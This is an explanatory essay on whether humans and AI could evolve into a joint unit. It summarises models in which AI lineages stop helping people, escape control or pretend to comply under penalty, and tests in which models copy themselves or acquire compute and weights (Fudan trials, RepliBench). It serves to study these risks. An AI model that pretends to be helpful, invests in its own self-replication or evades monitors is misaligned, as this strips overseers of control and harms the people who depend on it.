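He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells, where an even mix looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones, with about 100 cells each. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds, much as one *Paramecium* excluded the other in Gause's test tubes. When they kept the yellowest communities instead,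 both strains persisted. Choosing communities by color had made the pair a unit of selection, which was enough to prevent exclusion. Rainey expects that bacteria kept under such a rule would eventually evolve ties of their own and no longer need the rule. Mathematical models support this prediction, but the experiment has not shown that it happens.

### Children who inherit their parents' AI

Rainey proposes a law as the scaffold for humans and AI. It would require everyone to have a personal AI device, and parents to copy the contents of their devices to each new child's. Nobody would have to alter human genes or build an AI that could copy itself. Families would vary in what their AI had learned, children would resemble their parents in both genes and AI, and some combinations of human and AI would leave more descendants than others. The human and the AI together would then meet Lewontin's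 conditions for natural selection.

The rule that each child's AI starts as a copy of the parents' matters more than the device, because it creates the resemblance between generations. Suppose one family's AI has learned to notice illness early, while another's has learned to keep its users awake playing games. Under this rule, these differences persist and selection can act on them. They disappear if every child gets the same new assistant, however advanced it is. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) adds that the hardware and operating system can change as often as people like, as long as what the AI has learned about living with its users is passed on.

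Parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, but Rainey recognises that this is ordinary cultural transmission. He also worries that a state or religious group could require every family to pass on an AI that served the state's or group's aims.

One objection is that the same reasoning applies to hammers, which also affect people's lives and can pass from parents to children. Rainey replies that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two could become dependent on each other much faster. That is a good reason to expect AI to matter more, but it concerns only speed. A society that made every family pass on its hammer would also create a composite of humans and hammers, though a very weak one.

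### A global system that does not reproduce

In a September 2025 opinion article in PNAS, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, extended the idea beyond personal devices. They imagined a single AI system spread through the world's institutions. It would not reproduce, but it would advise people, learn from them and rewrite some of its own code. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes their proposed division of labour, in which humans would provide reproduction and energy and AI would be the hub for information. Rainey and Hochberg saw early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they receive, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

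Hochberg called such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more stable forms of life resulted. According to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the two researchers also thought it was hard to predict whether the result would be adaptive, and wanted people to steer the process to keep their agency.

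A global AI system is a weaker candidate for a composite individual than the inherited devices described in 2023. If everyone relies on the same AI, there are no competing human-AI combinations for selection to act on. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds 2025), a blog post that reproduces the article's opening, suggests that selection could instead act on competing cultures that have absorbed different AI systems. But Rainey argued in 2023 that human societies do not produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives. One society can replace another without either having reproduced as a unit, as grey squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain.

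### Three fates for what a lineage makes

The archaeon and the bacterium were separate lineages before they merged, whereas people made AI. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) is mainly about this difference. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within the lineage it later joins. Rainey describes three possible outcomes for such a component.

Something new that a lineage produces usually stays part of that lineage. A duplicated gene, for example, may take on a new function, but it is still one of the organism's genes. Tools and language have greatly changed human evolution, yet they depend on people to sustain them.

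Occasionally, part of an evolving unit starts to evolve separately. A cancer normally dies with its host, but a few have become contagious and evolve as lineages of their own. Tasmanian devils have two such cancers, which are usually fatal and spread when the animals bite each other. Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, compared the DNA of 119 tumours and estimated that one cancer arose around 1986 and the other around 2011. Some local devil populations have fallen by as much as 80 percent, according to *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits*.

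A contagious cancer of dogs has done far less harm. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* puts its age at 4,000 to 8,500 years and reports that the tumours usually shrink after three to nine months, so dogs and the cancer have long coexisted. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* puts its age at about 11,000 years and reports that the cancer has replaced its mitochondria with ones from its hosts at least five times. Although the cancer escaped the dog it arose in, it still depends on dogs for food, transport and replacement mitochondria. An AI lineage could likewise escape human control and evolve against people's interests while still relying on power stations and data centres that people run.

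The remaining possibility is that the lineage builds the component into its own reproduction. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that first exploited simple groups of cells later helped to start new groups, much as eggs and sperm produce new bodies. Rainey calls this an autogenic transition when the new component and the old lineage vary, reproduce and pass on their traits together. Extended phenotypes such as beaver dams are different because they stay in the environment and do not become part of how the animals reproduce.

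### Which kinds of AI could join a composite

Rainey then considers three routes by which AI might become part of such a unit. In one, AI systems persist and improve through retraining but do not reproduce, like the global system of 2025. He thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. They can change which people do well, but humans and AI have no joint offspring, so this route does not create a unit that selection can act on. The route would come closer if institutions allowed people to have children only together with a particular AI system, though even then only the humans would be reproducing.

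On another route, AI systems first become separate replicating lineages and then form lasting partnerships with people. Such a partnership could create a single unit, as one did in the origin of the complex cell, if people and AI came to share their reproductive success. Until then their interests could diverge, and each side would need ways to punish a partner that cheated or to choose a better one. During this stage AI would be a second population, and it might become a rival instead of forming a unit with people.

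The last route is the inherited AI of 2023, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate. The human-AI pair has offspring from the start because a rule ties copying the AI to having children. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable", but by 2026 he was describing his analysis as speculative. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper sets out how to recognise a transition and does not predict one.

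### Companies that could have offspring

Rainey's most practical example is a company. Companies vary and compete, but they rarely produce new companies that resemble them, because much of what makes a company successful is in the habits of its staff. Schönfeldt says in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that the main obstacle is the cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. AI could remove much of that cost.

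Suppose an accounting firm stores its procedures, knowledge and way of training recruits in an AI system. To start a new firm in another city, someone copies the system, and the copy hires and trains local people. The new firm resembles the old one because both run on the same stored routines. It can found others if it makes money, but it will found none if it can't pay for staff and computers.

Competition would then favour firms that copy themselves accurately. Suppose two firms with equally profitable routines each start with one office, and every office that uses the routine properly opens one new office a year. At the first firm, staff often do things their own way, so only half of the new offices keep the routine. At the second, the AI selects recruits who follow instructions, so nine in ten keep it. After five years, about 8 offices use the routine at the first firm and about 25 at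 the second. Obedient accountants would become more common even if nobody intended it. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

Restaurant chains already do something similar with manuals and training courses, so the example requires only a cheaper and more exact way of copying a business. A company could also reproduce faster than humans do, with several generations of offspring in a decade.

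But the humans in the company do not reproduce as part of it. Accountants' children do not inherit their parents' jobs, and each new office recruits strangers, much as each young squid acquires its own bacteria. By Wilmsen and Kost's standard, this is not a complete transition, because humans would still have their own line of descent. The company could still be a Darwinian unit, with the AI as its inherited part and people as replaceable staff. That may be worse for the staff than a true merger, since the company's success would not depend on whether they had children or how well they lived after leaving.

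### The position of the mitochondrion

Rainey argues that starting a composite would not ensure that people stay in charge of it: "The autogenic origin of AI would confer no protection." Selection on the composite favours whatever arrangement leaves the most offspring, regardless of which part came first. Tasmanian devils' tumours, for example, grew from devil cells but still kill devils. Stammnitz and colleagues note that one cancer's resemblance to its hosts may help it avoid rejection by their immune systems.

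Rainey also warns that the division of labour could leave humans essential but subordinate. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the rest, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion. If control goes to the partner that handles information, it could go to AI. Rainey thinks people alive today would probably be horrified by such a future, but that those living in it would barely be aware of having lost anything.

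Becoming part of a larger unit differs from being displaced. Mitochondria are still present in enormous numbers, in almost every complex cell, because the cell needs them. If AI needed people for reproduction and energy, the human population might stay large, and so do well by the measure used in the competition equations, while individuals lost control over work, partners and children. Szathmáry uses the same biological term, "major transition", for a different outcome. In the announcement by HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warns of a transition in which evolvable AI would "replace or at least dominate humans".

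Dependence also may not have to be as permanent as the mitochondrion suggests. A marine alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, contains a former bacterium that turns nitrogen from the air into a usable form. The two have evolved together for about 91 million years. *Living together* reports that they divide in step and that the former bacterium imports many proteins made by its host, so biologists now count it as part of the cell. Yet *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* notes that the alga can lose its partner in the laboratory when researchers supply nitrogen in another form. Similarly, people who could still get information and help without AI might be able to leave a partnership with it. As long as the partnership rested on a law, as in Rainey's example, they could repeal that law.

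### Signs of a transition

No human-AI pair yet reproduces as a unit. Most people reach AI through a company's servers, and when the company replaces a model, it changes the AI half of millions of pairs at once. The decision to retire GPT-4o, for example, did not depend on how many children its users had. Children also pick up AI tools from friends and schools, so people and their AI tools don't form a joint line of descent.

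Human generations are also very long compared with those of AI models. With the same 10 percent advantage as the pretending models described earlier, families with an inherited AI would also need nearly 50 generations, or about 1,200 years, to grow from 1 percent of the population to a majority. Rainey could answer that only what the AI has learned has to survive when developers replace a model, but at the present pace it would have to survive more than a thousand replacements. *Cognition spaces* (2026) also suggests that pairs of humans and AI might become a new unit of selection over "extended timescales".

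Wilmsen and Kost describe several ways to test whether a transition is complete. Researchers can swap partners between pairs, as they have done with the gut microbes of two species of bug, to see whether the new combinations do worse. They can also remove one partner to see whether the other survives, or compare the partners' family trees to see whether they match. Swapping would be easy to try with personal AI systems, but a poor result might only show that the new assistant did not yet have enough information about its user. Removal would mostly measure dependence, and many people depend on the power grid without being considered one individual with it. Matching family trees would be much better evidence, but they would take many human generations to appear.

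The biological categories are vague as well. *Organellar Evolution* argues that no strict border separates a microbe living in a cell from a part of that cell. Researchers also disagree about whether humans have already undergone an evolutionary transition without AI. According to a talk abstract from KLI, an Austrian research institute, they disagree because the definitions are unclear: some think genetic mixing between groups stalled a human transition, while others think institutions or large societies completed it. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* adds that people find it hard to recognise a larger unit of which they would be the parts.

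Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human-AI composite might have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to think as one. Investigators therefore could not rely on noticing a shared mind. More useful early signs would be in how people and companies copy AI systems. For example, laws or customs might tie a child's AI to the parents' AI, or new firms might inherit their routines from an older firm's AI and outcompete firms that don't. The pattern among firms could appear within years, and investigators could trace it through business records.

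## A model in which humans and AI depend on each other

Humans and AI could depend on each other for a long time without merging. This is the coupled-system model. Biologists call such a relationship mutualism if each population increases the other's growth. In 1863, Butler predicted a similar relationship, in which machines would treat people kindly because they needed human labour.

In November 2026, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management tested Butler's prediction with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They found that dependence can favour AI systems that benefit humans, but only if people help those systems more than they help other AI systems, and only while AI can't easily manage without that help. Even then, the benefit may be too small to stop the human population from shrinking.

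### Instances, lineages and shared failures

In this model, an AI instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard AI model. A larger AI model counts as several instances, so the size of the AI population measures computing power in use. A lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited way of behaving, such as a model family. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year, so between 25 and 120 AI generations pass in each human generation.

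Each instance earns resources, such as revenue, that can pay for new instances. It can put everything into new instances or give up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public-health work. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour self-directed and the second aligned. These terms describe only behaviour and don't imply that an instance cares about people or wants anything. A lineage's aligned share, f, is the proportion of its instances that are aligned, and later generations inherit it.

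This meaning of "aligned" is narrower than the usual one. If an assistant gives paying customers good advice but all of its revenue goes to running more copies of it, it would count as self-directed, even though its customers are better off.

Instances in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure, such as a fault in the weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown, can hit all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and a failure in their shared systems could have affected them all. In the model, such an event is a shock, which occurs with probability p in each AI generation.

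After a shock, an instance has successors only if something restores it. The lineage's autonomous restoration capacity, A, is the average number of successors an instance has without human help. Human restoration capacity, H, is the number of additional successors it has if people restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability s, their targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they restore only aligned instances, and at s = 0.5 they choose without regard to how an instance behaved.

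| Average successors per instance | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | sH + A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)H + A | m |

Here m is the number of successors that a self-directed instance can pay for in a normal generation. Alignment slows a lineage's growth in normal times but, if people target well, saves more of its instances after a shock.

### Helping humans as insurance

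Insurance of this kind can be worth having even when it lowers the average return. In an example from *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the environment rewards one action in 80 percent of generations and another in the remaining 20 percent, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A copy that always takes the first action succeeds 80 percent of the time, but if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the other action. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its copies take the first action and 20 percent take the second, although copies then succeed only 68 percent of the time on average. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and investors spread their money for the same reason.

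The same reasoning applies to helping humans. Suppose that shocks have a probability of 0.02, alignment uses a tenth of an instance's resources, targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself. For simplicity, suppose also that a self-directed instance exactly replaces itself in a normal generation, and that each restored instance has one successor. Several lineages start with 1,000 instances each and go through 49 normal generations and one shock.

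| Aligned share | Instances after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 61 |
| 20% | 74 |
| 40% | 54 |
| 100% | 6 |

The shock destroys the purely self-directed lineage, which loses nothing in normal times. The fully aligned lineage survives the shock intact, but by then its losses from helping have left little of it. A lineage that devotes a fifth of its instances to helping does best. If instances earned more, every number in the table would rise by the same factor, so the ranking would not change.

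To find the best share in general, take the average number of successors in each state from the first table. In a shock, an instance in a lineage with aligned share f has (1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H successors on average, and in a normal generation it has m(1 − fc). Population growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

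growth rate = p log[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the share that natural selection favours. With perfect targeting and no autonomous restoration, the condition is p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc). The left side is the benefit of slightly more help when a shock comes, and the right side is the resulting loss in normal generations. The solution is f = p/c, which is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20 in the example.

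### Hedge, leakage and substitution

When targeting is imperfect or AI can partly restore itself, the favoured share has two deductions:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

The favoured share is zero if the result is below zero, and one if it is above one. Lo and Zhao call the three terms the hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of help as insurance, which rises when shocks are more common or help takes fewer resources. Leakage is the loss of incentive when people restore self-directed instances by mistake, since those instances get the protection without contributing to it. Substitution is the loss of incentive when the lineage can restore itself. It depends on the ratio A/H, so the lineage's own capacity matters only relative to what people can offer.

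The same example, with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy | Autonomous capacity as a share of human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.204 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
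| 85.5% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The incentive for AI to help people can vanish before AI becomes independent. Once AI can do about a fifth as much to restore itself as people can, selection favours no help, even if people target their restoration perfectly. Even if AI can do nothing to restore itself, people must target with an accuracy above about 85.5 percent to keep the incentive in place. Smaller failures also add up. If accuracy is 95 percent and AI can do a tenth as much to restore itself as people can, only about 4 percent of instances would help.

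The hedge is also small when shocks are rare. If a shock came once every thousand AI generations instead of once every fifty, and the penalty for helping stayed the same, at most 1 percent of instances would help.

### Benefits that every lineage shares

Butler's argument fails in this model if people do not distinguish between AI systems. Suppose one lineage helps to keep hospitals running and its rival does nothing for humans. The healthier human population can then repair more data centres after a shock, but it repairs them for both lineages. The helpful lineage uses its resources to produce a benefit that its rival shares without contributing. The favoured aligned share is therefore zero at a targeting accuracy of 0.5, however much AI as a whole depends on people.

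The helpful lineage could also fall behind quickly. With a 5 percent disadvantage per AI generation, 50 AI generations to a human generation and few shocks, a fully aligned lineage's size relative to a self-directed rival would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value within one human generation.

People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, for example with data, hardware or money. Let B be the reward as a fraction of what an instance ordinarily earns. Selection favours full alignment if

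(2s − 1)B ≥ c

This resembles the condition for helping a relative that Hendrycks applied to AI, but with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness, so accurate rewards can favour helping just as kinship does. At 95 percent accuracy, a reward of about 11 percent of ordinary earnings would cover a cost of 10 percent, even if shocks were very rare. A smaller reward also helps. With perfect targeting and no autonomous restoration, a reward of half the cost would raise the favoured share from 0.20 to 0.40.

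The way people support AI now seems closer to rewards than to rescue after disasters, since customers already pay for systems that are useful to them. But customers may also pay for a system that harms other people, and those rewards are poorly targeted from the point of view of humanity as a whole.

### How dependence erodes

The incentive to help humans can disappear if a lineage can protect itself instead. Each instance could spend some of its resources on backup data centres or repair robots. In the running example, a lineage that spends 1 percent of its resources on help can make a tenth of its instances aligned, and people will restore those after a shock. If spending the same 1 percent on backups would save more than a tenth of the instances, selection favours backups.

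More generally, the lineage switches to self-reliance when a unit of investment produces more than (2s − 1)H/c units of restoration. It switches abruptly rather than gradually, continuing to invest in insurance but no longer relying on humans for any of it. Better targeting and stronger human repair capacity both raise the threshold, so people could delay the switch by becoming more useful partners.

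Dependence can also erode without new technology as the AI population grows, an effect Lo and Zhao call dilution. Suppose people can restore 1,000 instances after a shock, and a lineage can restore 1 percent of its instances by itself. With 1,000 instances, autonomous capacity is a hundredth of human capacity, and the favoured aligned share is 0.19. With 10,000 instances, each can expect only a tenth as much human help, and the share falls to 0.10. It reaches zero at about 20,400 instances.

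Whether dilution is permanent depends on whether AI can keep growing with no human help at all. The condition is

p log A + (1 − p) log m > 0

which means that growth in normal generations must outweigh the losses in shocks. In the example, an instance would have to pay for an average of about 1.1 successors in a normal generation. If it can, the AI population grows without limit and help disappears for good. If it can't, shocks repeatedly reduce the AI population, and help may return when human support is plentiful again.

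A growing AI population dilutes human help only when that help is scarce, as it is when technicians have to visit each machine. It doesn't dilute help such as a software patch, because one patch can restore every copy.

### Targeting as a public good

People have to examine what AI systems do before they can favour the helpful ones, and that takes time and money. If everyone shares the benefits, each person does better by leaving the work to others. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect people to provide too little of it.

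Lo and Zhao represent this with two inherited types of human. One type targets its help at particular AI systems, at a disadvantage to itself, while the other restores AI systems indiscriminately. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the targeting type has fewer descendants and gradually disappears. Humans then target their help less accurately, selection among AI lineages stops favouring those that help humans, and everyone loses the benefit of aligned AI.

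The outcome can be different if the people who target keep some of the benefit, because targeting then becomes worthwhile once enough others do it too. In the running example, with no autonomous restoration, AI lineages have no reason to help until about 71 percent of people target perfectly, if the rest choose at random. Until then, people who target gain nothing. Past that level, more targeting brings more help from AI, which increases the gain from targeting. Once the gain outweighs the effort, targeting can spread to everyone.

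Human genes are unlikely to cause careless AI evaluation, and would do so slowly, but the same problem can arise among companies within a few years. A cloud provider that checked the conduct of every AI system before restoring it would pay for the checks and keep customers waiting, while most of the benefit would go to the public. Companies, unlike genes, are subject to law, so a government could require all providers to make the checks or fund them from taxes. The model cannot represent either policy.

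### How much help humans need

Selection can favour some help to humans without favouring enough. To find out how much is enough, Lo and Zhao use a simple equation for human population growth:

human growth rate = g + E[fb − (1 − f)d]

Here g is the rate at which humans would grow without AI, b is the benefit of aligned activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. E is humans' exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. As AI becomes more abundant, the aligned share that humans need approaches

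required share = (d − g/Emax)/(b + d)

where Emax is the upper limit of exposure. If there is no limit, the term g/Emax is zero.

This coexistence threshold applies when AI can outgrow humans even without human restoration. Both populations grow without limit if the favoured aligned share is above the required share. If it is below, the human population falls towards zero and the ratio of AI to humans keeps rising.

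Suppose exposure has no limit and aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm. Humans then need at least a third of AI activity to be aligned. In the running example, selection never favours more than a fifth, so humans would eventually die out while AI was still helping them. A fifth would be enough only if aligned activity did more than four times as much good as self-directed activity did harm. AI would still give some help until its autonomous capacity reached 20 percent of human capacity, but if humans needed a tenth of AI activity to be aligned, that capacity would have to stay below about 10 percent.

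### A race between two populations

The simulations also let human restoration capacity rise with the number of humans, so more people can provide more help. Human population growth then in effect makes AI more willing to help, and AI's help makes the population grow faster. Population decline reinforces itself in the same way.

Two of the simulations start from the same conditions: shocks have a probability of 0.10, help uses 20 percent of resources, targeting is 98 percent accurate and humans need an aligned share of 0.32. At the start, human capacity is too small to produce that much help. For humans to avoid decline, their capacity has to grow to almost six times AI's autonomous capacity before AI becomes abundant enough to cause it.

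In one simulation, five shocks in the first human generation slow AI down. By the fourth human generation, the aligned share has passed 0.32, after which the human population grows without limit. In the other, only one shock hits AI in the first generation, so AI multiplies faster, the human population begins to decline, and the aligned share falls to zero. Over 1,000 random sequences of shocks, humans won this race within ten human generations in 52 percent of cases. That percentage depends on starting conditions that the researchers chose, so it is not a forecast. The simulations show that early chance could settle the outcome and that humans could benefit when AI suffers more failures.

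In a third simulation, AI cannot restore itself. Targeting is only 80 percent accurate, and the favoured aligned share of 0.20 is too low, so humans begin to decline. With fewer people to restore AI, each shock cuts it back more severely, and it collapses. Most of the harm to humans then ends, so they recover, and AI later grows again.

Lo and Zhao prove more generally that AI cannot drive the number of humans to zero if AI cannot restore itself at all, human restoration capacity falls to zero as the human population does, and exposure to AI has an upper limit.

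This protection only keeps the human population from approaching zero in the equations. The population can still become very small, and small populations can die out for other reasons, as the Neanderthals may have done. The protection also requires AI's autonomous capacity to be exactly zero. Even a capacity well below what AI would need to grow without people removes the guarantee.

### Penalties and pretence

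People can also stop unwanted AI systems from spreading, for example by refusing to deploy them. To study this, Lo and Zhao set aside shocks and rewards and compare four types of AI. A self-directed type accepts the penalty whenever people identify it. A compliant type gives up 10 percent of its growth to help people. A display type gives up 15 percent to look helpful, and an escape type gives up 20 percent to copy itself where people have no control. People misjudge 10 percent of self-directed and compliant systems, so they penalise some that are helpful.

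The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what a self-directed system would achieve with no penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Complying with people's wishes is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. If the penalty is lower, ignoring their wishes works best, and if it is higher, honest systems lose so much to mistaken punishment that pretending to comply works better.

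The formulas also suggest that accurate evaluation matters more than severe punishment. If people made mistakes in 5 percent of cases instead of 10, the upper limit would disappear, and compliance would do best under any penalty above about 11 percent. But if looking helpful took less effort than being helpful, no penalty would make compliance the fastest-growing type.

People need some ability to work without AI to enforce penalties, and that ability can erode too. Lo and Zhao treat it as another form of insurance, which helps people when AI fails but slows their growth the rest of the time. Suppose that independence reduces people's growth by 30 percent, that only independent people reproduce during an AI failure, and that 50 AI generations pass in each human generation. In one of the paper's examples, at least 40 percent of people must stay independent to make compliance worthwhile. If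 AI fails once in 100 AI generations, selection favours full independence. If it fails once in 500, the favoured level falls to about 32 percent, which is too low to maintain control. More reliable AI could therefore leave people less able to control it.

### How far to trust the results

The model assumes that self-directed AI harms human growth, rather than deriving this from AI's use of land or energy or its effect on wages. If self-directed systems merely left people alone, d would be zero, and humans would need no help from AI to keep growing. The model is therefore much better evidence about when selection would favour AI that helps humans than about whether humans would die out without that help.

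The assumption that copies act independently may matter even more. A lineage can insure itself only if some of its instances help while others do not. Copies with the same weights may behave alike, and an appendix to the paper covers the case where the whole lineage acts together. Selection then favours full alignment or none. With the running example's values and perfect targeting, alignment is the better choice only if autonomous capacity is below about 0.6 percent of human capacity, compared with 20 percent when copies act separately. If the lineage cannot restore itself, targeting must be at least 99.4 percent accurate for alignment to be the better choice. Real copies act differently when their users and instructions differ, so they probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

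Most of the results also assume that each population has already reached the behaviour that selection favours, which could take a very long time. In the running example, a lineage with the ideal aligned share of 20 percent grows only about 0.4 percent per AI generation faster than one with a share of 10 percent. If it started at a hundredth of its rival's size, it would need an average of nearly 1,200 AI generations to catch up, or about 300 years at four generations a year. Lo and Zhao found similar delays when they simulated people ceasing to enforce penalties. With 50 AI generations to a human generation, the average aligned share over the first human generation was still at least 0.87, although it was falling towards values between 0.20 and 0.48. One human generation of good behaviour after controls ended would therefore be weak evidence that the behaviour would last.

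AI systems that learn could adapt much faster. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares natural selection with inherited learning and with a search in which AI agents generate and test variants of themselves. When learning works well enough, self-directed search is the fastest and selection is the slowest. But the search moves towards whatever its evaluator measures, so if the evaluator is wrong, searching harder reaches the wrong behaviour sooner. Faster adaptation therefore makes the assumption of immediate adjustment more realistic, but it does not ensure that AI would adopt the behaviour the coexistence model predicts.

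The model also leaves out companies, so its instances have no owners. Companies currently decide how to spend AI's revenue and which systems to restore. After an outage, a company will normally restore its own product because the product makes money, whether or not it has helped humanity, and that could make targeting poor. But a company can also choose to build helpful systems even when they grow more slowly, and it can stop a lineage from investing in its own survival.

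Nobody has estimated the model's parameters. There is no record of failures that destroyed every unrestored copy of an AI lineage, so even the probability of a shock is a guess. To test how much these guesses matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from broad ranges, with no rewards and no autonomous restoration. The favoured aligned share was enough for humans in only 2.4 percent of combinations. The figure was 99.7 percent with more frequent shocks, better targeting, cheaper help and a lower required share. Without any of those changes, rewards worth 20 percent of an instance's earnings raised it from 2.4 to 36.4 percent. These percentages are shares of the chosen ranges, not estimates of the chance that humans will survive, but they suggest that rewarding good behaviour in normal times would help more than relying on AI's need for rescue.

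### Bargaining and governance

Other models of mutual dependence leave out the shared shocks. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI bargaining over resources. An AI that does not care about people will give up at most the part of its output that depends on them. If it could produce 70 percent as much without humans, it would leave them no more than 30 percent of resources. With enough bargaining power, the AI could leave people worse off than before it existed, even if it depended on them completely. Dependence might therefore keep humans alive, as in the coexistence model, without keeping them well off.

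Mohseni also considers competition among AI variants, and again the result depends on how people treat them. Suppose a caring variant leaves humans 10 percent of its resources and an uncaring one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 30 percent of their resources, the average penalty is 15 percent, and caring systems keep their lead. If monitors catch only 30 percent, the average penalty is 9 percent, and uncaring systems spread. When the monitors are AI systems from the same population, the tipping point in the first example is one third. Once uncaring systems exceed that share of the population, they take over because too few monitors are still reliable.

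Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, gives governance a much larger role. In this model, humans and AI meet each other's needs. For example, people provide energy, maintenance and legitimacy, while AI provides memory and prediction. Each side therefore strengthens the other, while governance and natural limits on growth restrain both. If these restraints are always stronger than the mutual reinforcement, the system has a single stable state and reaches it from any starting point. Chakraborty calls this state a coexistence equilibrium, but the proof shows only that it is stable, not that humans do well in it.

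Chakraborty therefore also ran simulations that track human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. The coexistence index in the table is high when the first three are high and conflict is low. The domination index measures how far AI's advantage exceeds human viability and governance.

| | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
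| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance prevents domination but also suppresses the development that makes AI useful. In the penalty model, the reason for restraint is instead that severe penalties reward pretence.

In another test, Chakraborty varied the initial levels of AI development and governance. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination and 7 percent to a state in which neither side gained much. The first figure is close to the 52 percent in the coexistence model only by coincidence, since the latter is a share of random histories from a single starting point and Chakraborty's model has no element of chance. AI domination mostly followed when AI was already highly developed at the start. This supports establishing governance early, though the variables are abstract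 and the simulations use no data from real societies.

The larger difference is that AI lineages do not compete with one another in Chakraborty's model. The model can show that a mutually beneficial relationship would be stable if AI systems kept behaving the same way, but not whether a system that contributed less to humans would spread at the expense of one that contributed more. In the coexistence model, mutualism breaks down because systems that contribute less spread in this way.

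## How far AI can reproduce without humans today

AI can be a rival population only if it has some reproductive independence, meaning that AI systems would keep spreading, improving and running if humans stopped helping. Without any, it is much more like equipment or livestock. In Lo and Zhao's running example, AI lineages stop helping people once they can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. Nobody has measured how close real systems are to that point, and the other models of AI depend on the answer too.

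Companies, workers, machines and models share the work of reproducing AI. Something has to copy the weights, and if the population is to evolve, it also has to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Someone has to design better models, pay for the computers they run on, and supply those computers with power and spare parts. AI systems are already good at some of these tasks and can't do others at all, so a high score on one test doesn't show that they can reproduce without humans.

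### Copying

In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in China asked two freely downloadable models to make running copies of themselves. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50 percent of trials and Qwen2.5 in 90 percent. To count as a success, the copy had to work like the original and run separately from it. But the models already had access to the copy's destination, and the post describes the feat as rather trivial.

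The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divided self-replication into 86 tasks in *RepliBench* (2025). The tasks cover four stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies, and keeping them running for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though the models succeeded at many tasks and were improving fast. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, for example, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that lasted. Later in 2025, the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* described the same pattern in newer models, which were best at obtaining computing power and money and worst at the later stages.

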